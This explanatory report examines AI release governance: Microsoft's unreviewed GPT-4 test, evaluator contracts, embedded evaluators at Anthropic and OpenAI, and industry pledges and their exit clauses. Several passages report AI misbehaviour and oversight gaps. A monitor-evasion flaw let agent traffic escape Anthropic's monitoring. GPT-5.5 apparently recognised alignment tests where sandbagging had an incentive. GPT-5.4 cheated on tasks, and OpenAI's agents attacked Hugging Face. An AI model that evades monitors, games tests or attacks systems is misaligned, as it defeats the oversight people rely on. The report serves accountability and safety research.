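Directors seem to have heard little about releases in general at that time. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT without telling the board, as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the same month as the complaints from India.

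### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

The third dispute was about whether a model had to go to the joint board. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No", according to a Verge report that techyes (2026) republished.

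Murati testified that after speaking to Altman she checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021. Her answer implies that Kwon did not support what Altman had told her, though Kwon might describe the exchange differently.

The model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4. Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, used that name when he put the same allegation to an expert witness, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, which went further than the reported parts of Murati's testimony. Schizer was giving his opinion on facts that Molo asked him to assume, so his evidence cannot show that OpenAI skipped the review.

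Murati's testimony is fairly strong evidence that Altman made the claim and that it was wrong. She gave it under penalty of perjury, as Futurism's *Under Oath* pointed out, and she did not consistently oppose Altman. She called her criticism of him "completely management related" and said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive when the directors briefly dismissed him in 2023. However, she now runs a competing AI company and, by her own account, had a difficult working relationship with him.

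The claim that GPT-4 Turbo was exempt from review might have sounded reasonable, because reviews depended on capability thresholds and an update to a model that the board had already examined might not cross a new one. But Microsoft's published material did not specify who would decide whether it did. If the chief executive can settle the question by reporting what the lawyers think, the person who wants to release the model also decides whether it gets a review. As written, OpenAI's 2025 framework handles this better, because it leaves unclear cases to the Safety Advisory Group.

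### Why the review did not stop the Bing test

Microsoft had a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 that it could deploy in India, and OpenAI reportedly did not want it to. This reverses the positions in most of the agreements that this report considers, where an outsider is trying to restrain a developer.

If the New Yorker is correct, OpenAI objected and Microsoft went ahead, which clearly puts OpenAI at least at the level of advice on the ladder of rights set out earlier. Whether OpenAI also had a stop right depends on what Microsoft had promised. If Microsoft had promised to wait for the joint board's approval, either company's members might have been able to block the test by withholding approval, depending on the board's voting rules. If Microsoft had promised only to submit models for review, it broke a procedural rule, but OpenAI never had the power to refuse. The public description fits both readings.

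A right to stop deployment would have needed a means of enforcement, and there is no sign that OpenAI had one. It trained its models on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, and a few teams inside Microsoft had access to the models' code and weights, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Lokmat Times. That report dates from after the Bing launch, so it does not prove that the Bing team had the weights in November 2022. But Microsoft was evidently able to put the model in front of users without anyone at the joint board having to enable access. If OpenAI had served the early model only from systems it controlled, it could have blocked Microsoft's access until the board had met. In practice, the safeguard depended on Microsoft's staff remembering to ask for the board's approval and waiting for it.

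The bypass also had no visible consequence for Microsoft. The tests were approved afterwards, the wider launch went ahead, and Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023. The retroactive approval may be the most damaging part, because it gives product teams reason to expect that skipping a review will, at worst, delay approval.

OpenAI was poorly placed to demand more, because it needed Microsoft's computers to train its next model and would hesitate to punish Microsoft over a small trial in a search engine. OpenAI's directors might have pushed for more, but they apparently did not hear of the test from the chief executive. Users in India had no part in the arrangement and, according to the New Yorker, did not know that they were trying an unreleased model.

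Only publicity remained, and it came more than a year late. The specific allegation reached the press because Kokotajlo quit and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause. He said he was prepared to lose about $1.7 million in equity, most of what he owned. OpenAI later said it would not take back equity from former employees. A safety arrangement that depends on employees being willing to risk that much will expose few breaches.

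### The argument that the model posed little risk

A defender of Microsoft can fairly argue that the test posed little risk. It was small, it mixed the early model's output with other results, and the known complaints concern a rude or erratic chatbot rather than serious injury. Campbell herself told the court that the model did not present a huge risk. Microsoft also had a reason to test on the public. Yusuf Mehdi, its vice president in charge of consumer marketing, told Axios in February 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes this remark critically, but a limited trial with real users does find faults that staff miss, and Microsoft later listed gradual release among its safeguards for Bing.

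The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's report on the model's risks, supports part of this defence. It found that GPT-4 was not vastly better at cybersecurity than earlier models. But it also found that, without safety mitigations, GPT-4 could give more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities than its predecessors. It is not publicly known how many of those mitigations the Indian version had. It is also easier to judge the risk low now than it was in November 2022, when the joint board had yet to examine what the model could do and Microsoft was relying on a conclusion that the board's review was meant to provide.

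Campbell replied that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" and to know that people were following its safety processes reliably. Schizer took a similar view of the GPT-4 Turbo allegation. He said that if it was true, a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

This position is more convincing, mainly because nobody can tell in advance for which model a review will matter. A team that skips a review without trouble learns that it can, and will do the same with a model whose dangers are less familiar. If a partner ran even a small unreviewed trial of a model like GPT-6 Astra, it would be hard to excuse just because the GPT-4 test did no harm.

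Strict review of every minor trial would slow down useful testing and might encourage staff to treat the process as a formality. The companies could have exempted small tests, with limits on the number of users and the features involved. It would then have been clear whether Microsoft's trial broke the rules.

### What became of the joint board

OpenAI and Microsoft have renegotiated their partnership since the test, but it is unclear whether the joint board still exists. The trial coverage of their later deals focuses on the financial terms. Schizer testified about the 2023 investment and OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation, which restructured Microsoft's economic stake, and questioned whether OpenAI's nonprofit had received fair value. Neither company appears to have announced that it abolished the board or strengthened its powers after Microsoft's admission.

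The companies now seem to decide separately, since neither company's approval rules, as described in the previous section, give the other a vote. An unpublished contract could still provide for a joint review. If none does, an objection from Microsoft would not delay an OpenAI release, and OpenAI's control over Microsoft's use of a model would depend on the licence terms and on who holds the weights.

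## What independent evaluators may see, publish and stop

Microsoft could test GPT-4 on Bing users without a joint review because it had a working copy of the model. Private evaluators rarely have a copy. They usually get access to a model on the developer's servers, under a contract that governs what they may do with the results. If they think a release is dangerous, their options depend on that contract, which outsiders seldom get to read.

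### OpenAI's contract terms

OpenAI published parts of its contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company uses outsiders for three kinds of work. Some run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, others review OpenAI's methods, and specialists such as biologists try the model on tasks from their field and score how well it helps. The post's appendix has three excerpts, which OpenAI calls "illustrative", from agreements on testing before release. Two call the evaluator a "Supplier" and the other uses "Researcher", so the excerpts probably come from more than one contract. Clauses that OpenAI did not publish could change the effect of these excerpts.

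Suppose the nonprofit testing Tern has signed these terms with Larkfield. In April it finds that Tern can plan an attack on a hospital's computer network, and it thinks the July release should wait.

The confidentiality clause limits whom the nonprofit can tell about its finding. It covers what the nonprofit learns about the developer's business and technology, the nonprofit's own work, and the terms of the agreement. The nonprofit can report its finding to Larkfield, but it cannot warn the hospitals, speak to a newspaper or ask another evaluator to check the result. It also could not show a journalist the clause to explain why it can't answer questions.

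The exceptions are of little use in a dispute about a coming release. The evaluator may disclose information that is already public, that it already had, or that it properly obtained from someone else. Under one excerpt, most of the duties end after two years, except for trade secrets. By then Tern's successors will be on sale. The same excerpt permits disclosures required by law or court order, if the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A court could therefore order the evaluator to hand over a finding it was not free to disclose voluntarily. The excerpts contain no exception for approaching a regulator unprompted, though whistleblower law might protect some people who did.

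The evaluator "retains, or OpenAI licenses back" the right to use its work for research, publication and teaching. This wording allows for contracts in which OpenAI owns the evaluator's reports and data, and the evaluator needs permission to use its own findings. Either way, the use must be non-commercial, must not reveal confidential information and must have OpenAI's approval, which limits how much ownership matters in a dispute.

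This approval requirement gives OpenAI its strongest control, because the evaluator must submit any publication for review and wait for written consent. OpenAI says in the post that it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt does not limit it to those grounds or set a deadline for its reply. If Larkfield refused in June, or took six weeks to answer, the nonprofit could not publish before the release.

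The nonprofit might still be unable to publish its results after the release. The excerpts treat the output of any model, including "versions and snapshots", as confidential until the general public can use that model. If the April snapshot differs from the model that ships in July, results from the snapshot could remain confidential after Tern is on sale. One excerpt does let researchers publish non-commercial results from the generally available version without approval. Under that wording, the nonprofit could repeat its test in July as an ordinary customer, although customers would already have the model. It could not repeat tests that need a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI gave some testers such versions, but the public never receives them.

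OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It promises that payment does not depend on the results, but makes no such promise about whether it hires an assessor again.

In practice OpenAI has approved critical reports, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on an earlier model, o1. Before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models, outside reviewers also examined how it had estimated the worst that someone could do by retraining them. OpenAI changed its procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. This is fair evidence that the company listens to outsiders, but it shows little about how OpenAI uses its power to refuse, because the public can read only the reports that OpenAI approved.

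Of the rights described in the first section, these terms give an evaluator the right to test and, in practice, to advise. The evaluator can publish with the developer's consent, but the excerpts give it no right to delay or stop a release.

### Why late tests have little leverage

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators who test a model before release often get limited access, information and time. By the time they test it, the developer has paid for the training and probably promised customers a release date. The developer can still add a filter or withhold a feature, but it cannot easily undo something the model learned months earlier.

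Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme (pursue their own goals while appearing to cooperate), has a further objection to late testing. It argues that tests of the final checkpoint, the saved version a developer intends to ship, will not be enough to assess this risk. It wants outsiders to carry out "training-run assessments", which cover intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

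A good test result can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its deployment. A scheming model would have a reason to fail on purpose, but GPT-5.5 answered correctly. However, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples, and in none of those in the comparison condition. It may have answered correctly because it was honest or because it recognised the test. Repeating the test on the same checkpoint would not settle which, but training records might, for instance by showing that a reward had encouraged deception.

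Apollo has an interest in the argument because it intends to do such assessments itself, but the GPT-5.5 result still supports the argument. The burden on developers may also be modest, at least at first. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out that outsiders can examine a training run while it is under way, without delaying the release. In early trials, developers could even run the evaluators' tests themselves.

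An evaluator that starts earlier has more time to persuade the developer, and problems are easier to fix at that stage. The developer can still ignore the evaluator's advice.

### Evaluators inside the company

Examining a model's training requires much more than access to the finished model. In 2026 developers began letting outsiders work in their offices as embedded evaluators, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's.

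Anthropic hosted the first in March, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that it largely escaped monitoring, a flaw METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. They also report that the monitors missed the work that agents passed to helper agents, a bug Anthropic fixed within a day of hearing about it. METR's public report describes no procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had declined.

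Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

The promises that followed were much broader. On 12 September, in an essay calling for slower AI development, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access". The team would get desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. Sam Altman pledged employee-like access at OpenAI the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

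### Anthropic's terms with METR

Anthropic announced in mid-October that six METR researchers had the promised access, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may then say publicly whether they were justified, provided it does not reveal what they cover.

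Press accounts differ on whether those categories limit what METR may see or only what it may publish. Infobae says that staff may not share customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture with METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, gives the same three categories as grounds for redaction. Anyone relying on these terms would need to know which account is right, because an evaluator can still weigh evidence that it has seen but may not publish.

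Anthropic's outside evaluators fall into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. An evaluator's power in a dispute therefore depends heavily on its tier.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access well, but METR, unlike a bank examiner, does not report to an authority that can order the company to change its practices.

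In a separate project at Anthropic from August to late October, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal.

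Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He also said that this project was separate from the embedded evaluators and had begun well before them. It is uncertain whether the newer terms would have produced a fuller report, because Amodei's September proposal allowed a developer to redact commercially sensitive information, the same reason McCandlish gave. If "commercially sensitive" is one of the predefined categories, the answer depends on how narrowly the parties defined it.

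Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's safety framework, the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her comment. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the framework. METR staff were free to disagree with Anthropic in public, but Anthropic would still decide whether it had crossed the threshold.

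### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce (which studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the internal workings of models). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that all four would get "deep access" to models and systems.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the limited assignments of four independent evaluators at OpenAI. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed a broader survey. METR and OpenAI have agreed only provisionally on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.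 Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that remain internal. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them.

Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. It will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

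A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for part of a training run. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. If it found nothing and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing unverified gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of information that embedded evaluators are best placed to collect.

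These terms fall short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are temporary, and Mowshowitz notes that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack and can talk to only some of the staff. None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. According to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a second-hand account of NPR's reporting, assessors may hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve management to speak to anyone else. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluations, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships.

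Mowshowitz also quotes three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, who see the programme as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more. The published terms bear out the researchers' main complaint, though dismissed employees may well hold a grudge.

The programme is still an improvement on the 2025 contracts. Apollo will see training records, and OpenAI cannot suppress a conclusion just because it dislikes it. OpenAI also appears willing to let outsiders report weaknesses. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring. The four-month engagement could lead to a longer one, and OpenAI has described it as a first phase. But an evaluator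 cannot object to a model that OpenAI finishes after the evaluator's contract ends.

### Three sets of proposed terms

Evaluators and researchers have proposed terms of their own. More than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days after the September pledges. Some signatories work for METR or Transluce, which would benefit from the conditions. The signatories ask for independent evaluators from several organisations, the same level of access as senior risk staff, openness about methods and terms, and protection from retaliation.

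Apollo Research's position comes from its argument for training-run assessments, its agreement with OpenAI and its standing rules. Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer, and it refuses work that would misrepresent its results. An evaluator with such a rule can withdraw over a dispute, but its withdrawal would not delay a release.

GovAI's paper is the most thorough. Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions, and most of the answers affect how strong an evaluator's position would be in a dispute.

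The paper first recommends that the evaluator be allowed to examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of models. An evaluator confined to one training run can say little about a problem elsewhere. The paper also recommends that the evaluator use live systems, staff and documents together, so that it can check what managers say against the logs. Larkfield would grant the evaluator's requests by default and give a reason for any refusal.

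The next two questions are how long an assessment lasts and when it takes place. A fixed period is easy to plan, but it ends on the agreed date even if the evaluator has just found something worrying. If the developer chooses when to invite evaluators, it may invite them when it expects good news. Reviews could instead be scheduled, unannounced, or triggered by events such as a jump in capability, though the evaluator often has to rely on the developer to report those events. The paper favours a continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents.

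The fifth question concerns the contract's general terms, including independence and a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. The sixth is publication. The options range from complete secrecy to a detailed report, and the authors want a detailed report at least every quarter. They also discuss an exit clause that would let the developer block the findings, so that the public learned only the review's purpose and dates. This might attract reluctant companies, but it would let them hide the findings that matter, and the authors recommend against letting developers block publication.

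Finally, they propose that a named senior employee should be accountable for the company's response to an unresolved concern, and that serious concerns should then go to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, the most serious could go to a government body.

The three proposals compare as follows when an evaluator and a developer disagree.

| | AI Evaluator Forum | Apollo Research, in its terms with OpenAI | GovAI |
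|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's publication | Findings and evidence | Two reports, with methods and limitations | Detailed reports at least quarterly |
| Developer's power to redact | Time-limited, to protect listed interests such as security and privacy | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Narrowly defined sensitive information |
| Route for an unresolved objection | Direct contact with the board | None announced | Senior safety employee, then the board; later, government in grave cases |
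| Developer's duty to answer | None listed | None announced | Publish reasons for rejecting recommendations |
| Stop right | No | No | No |

GovAI's terms would give the nonprofit testing Tern the most options. If it objected in June, it could take the matter past Larkfield's head of safety to the board, and Larkfield would eventually have to explain itself publicly. But Larkfield would not have to wait for either step before releasing Tern. It could do so in July while the board was still reading the complaint, and the quarterly report containing its explanation might not appear until September. The terms also don't specify how serious a concern must be before it goes to the board, and the two sides would probably argue about that first.

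Giving evaluators access to the board could still be valuable. OpenAI's directors relied on Altman for news of the joint safety board's decisions, and the Forum's condition of "prompt and unfiltered communication" would have given them another source. In each proposal, though, someone other than the evaluator has to decide to stop the release.

### Objections to giving evaluators more power

The best argument against a stop right is that the tests are still unreliable. OpenAI's playbook gives an example from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take humans. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. When reviewers excluded the tasks on which the model had cheated, the estimate fell to about six hours. A contract that barred the release of any model above ten hours would have blocked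 GPT-5.4 under the first estimate but not the second. Results also depend on how much computing the tester uses. In one British government test of cyberattack skills, a tenfold increase in the computing budget raised performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget tested. The playbook does not try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment.

Evaluators can reply that much of what they find inside a company is not a score. Engineers could check the monitoring flaw at Anthropic for themselves, without relying on benchmarks. The Forum also wants developers to embed several organisations across a range of risk areas and to let them share how their conclusions differ. Where their work overlaps, one team's mistake would be easier to catch. These points answer part of the objection, but a contract that let a single test score stop a release automatically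 would still be unwise at present. The case against a short delay is much weaker, since a few weeks would give both sides time to rerun a disputed test.

Dependence on the developer is harder to remove. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may soften their findings if they hope for more work or grow close to the developer's staff. Their remedies include rotating the people involved, having colleagues outside the company review the findings, and a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with the developer or a competitor. Some senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. The Forum would rule out evaluators that a developer owns or has other significant business with.

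Independent evaluation can be hard to distinguish from contract work, which Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment closely resembles. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence. Its work may be very useful to OpenAI, but a team that reports mainly to the developer's researchers is poorly placed to challenge the developer's decisions.

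Evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money, and an evaluator that loses its access can no longer do the work. The Forum calls for protection from retaliation in general, but the specific protections it lists concern lawsuits and funding. A developer could comply with both and still decline to renew the contract.

Developers also worry about security. Evaluators who work on site will overhear conversations and see systems outside their assignment, and a leak could help a competitor or a criminal. Charnock and colleagues answer that working on site can be safer than working remotely, because the developer does not have to provide access to the model over the internet. It can also issue its own laptops, log what evaluators do and screen what they take away. They argue that evaluators bound by a strict enough waiting period before joining a competitor might pose less risk than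 employees, who may be able to move straight to one.

This is persuasive for most technical material. It also suggests that developers should focus on controlling what information leaves the company, and be slower to restrict whom evaluators can talk to inside it. OpenAI's limits on conversations and messaging are harder to justify on security grounds if evaluators can already read its source code and training data. Some limits are still reasonable, because internal messages include personal and commercial matters unrelated to safety.

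Evaluators may find something that exposes the developer to lawsuits. Courts can demand evaluators' records, as when a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest procedures for handling such demands but conclude that developers will largely have to accept the risk, because an assessment that could never embarrass anyone would be of little use. They also recognise that voluntary assessments subject participating developers to scrutiny that competitors can avoid by keeping evaluators out.

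## Promises shared with other developers, and how developers leave them

Collective pledges are meant to spread the disadvantages of caution among rival developers by having them all promise the same thing at the same time. The large developers have made three since 2023. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed going further, with agreed limits on how fast companies improve their models.

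All three pledges leave each company in charge of its own releases. A signatory that thinks a competitor is about to break a pledge can complain, but it has no right to delay or stop the release of the competitor's model.

### The pledges from 2023 to 2026

Seven companies made the first pledge at the White House in July 2023. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* by the privacy organisation EPIC (2023). Eight more followed that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

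The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to test models before release, with help from outsiders, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, let outsiders report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The last two commitments were to research AI's risks to society and to use AI on problems such as disease. The pledge applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market and was to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

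A company could keep all eight commitments and still release a model that had done badly in testing. Fortune (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to hold back a model that exceeded the company's own risk thresholds. Each also had to explain how it would respond when a model reached a threshold, assign responsibility for this internally, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The text, as AGORA reproduces it, requires companies to explain how outsiders are involved in assessing the risks, "if at all". Companies may also withhold details that would reveal too much sensitive commercial information. The commitments set no penalty and name no body to rule on a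 breach.

The signatories had an uneven record before they met in Seoul. At the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, four large developers had agreed to let the British government's institute test models before release. Three of them had not provided that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The responsible British department said the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves" when the magazine asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

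The call to slow development grew out of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He also wanted to slow down because AI systems were increasingly doing the work of building their successors. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but by 2026 developers had plenty to study if they had the time.

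His plan has three steps. The first is embedded evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the second step could use checkpoints. A model with a certain ability, such as breaking into software unaided, would have to pass agreed safety tests before the company developed or deployed it further. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI systems improve other AI systems.

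Amodei defined pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard models, "and for third party evaluators to confirm this". It is unclear from this definition whether a company would have to wait for the confirmation. If it did, its evaluators would have something close to a right to stop deployment.

Nobody signed anything, though Sam Altman and Elon Musk replied to the essay with brief messages of support. Neither reply fully endorsed the plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. However, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report that Perfil published in Spanish as *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

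The fourth text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, followed on 29 September. Six executives signed it with President Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

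The Accord is 308 words long. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, including controls to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". It also promises that an internal team will check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess them, and an independent committee of its board will oversee these efforts and make sure that problems are fixed. The companies will also meet to develop common standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the wording.

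The Accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own. It is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, said in KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* that it was "no substitute for hard law" and gave the companies a lot of freedom. He has a point, particularly about release. The Seoul companies at least promised to hold a model back in extreme cases. The Accord's strongest duty is to fix problems, and a company could release a model while still working on the fix.

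The Accord may gain some legal weight indirectly. In December the Justice Department cited it in a memo on how companies should handle AI under existing law (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). If a signatory with weak controls came under criminal investigation, its promise could count against it. The department also wrote that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI, so a prosecutor is more likely to raise the Accord after harm occurs than to use it against a planned release.

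### Exit through a competitor's release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the clearest exit clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability. OpenAI reasons that the other model has already made severe harm more likely, so OpenAI's restrictions prevent less of it. For example, if anyone can get help with a dangerous virus from a rival's model, refusing to provide the same help protects fewer people.

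OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It must also share information to support the claim that its safeguards are more protective.

These conditions make the clause better than many exit clauses. A developer that had to announce and explain a lower standard would face questions that a quiet amendment would not raise. The requirement to stay stricter than the competitor also prevents two companies with the same clause from repeatedly lowering their standards in response to each other. But standards could still fall nearly to the level of the least careful developer in the world, even if that developer had never joined a pledge. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions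 are met.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. It justified releasing GPT-6 Astra by claiming that its safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders who want a promise to hold under competition should still read this clause first, because a rival's release is the most likely reason a developer would want to abandon the promise.

### Exit through a new policy

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards it had. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

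Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others with weaker protections carried on, the world could end up less safe, because the careful company would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models while careless ones set the pace. The argument is serious, and it applies to any promise a company makes alone. Competitors were already racing when Anthropic made the original pledge in 2023, so the pledge could guarantee little even then. Anthropic later decided that it could not keep the pledge in the situation where the pledge was most valuable.

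The new condition is also hard to satisfy, because Anthropic itself judges whether a lead is significant, and it could reasonably decide that the few months between leading American developers are not a significant lead.

It is unclear how the change fits with Anthropic's promise at Seoul, which has no exception for a close race. Anthropic could reply that each company sets its own thresholds and may revise them, and nobody has the authority to decide whether that reply is correct.

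Although Anthropic had given up a duty to pause, it still delayed training in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, also outlined legislation that would limit the pace for everyone, including "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from taking over their own improvement entirely. Through the year, he held fairly consistently that Anthropic would slow down by choice where it could, but wanted a rule that bound its competitors before it accepted one itself.

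### Exit through a narrow reading

Google kept its policy but disputed whether a promise applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the White House commitments, it had promised reports on "all new significant model public releases" within their scope. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, first to paying subscribers and within days to people with free accounts, but published no model card at the time.

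Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the company considered this an "experimental" release, meant to gather feedback before the full launch. She said documentation would come later. The company published a model card about three weeks after the release, but critics said it lacked detail.

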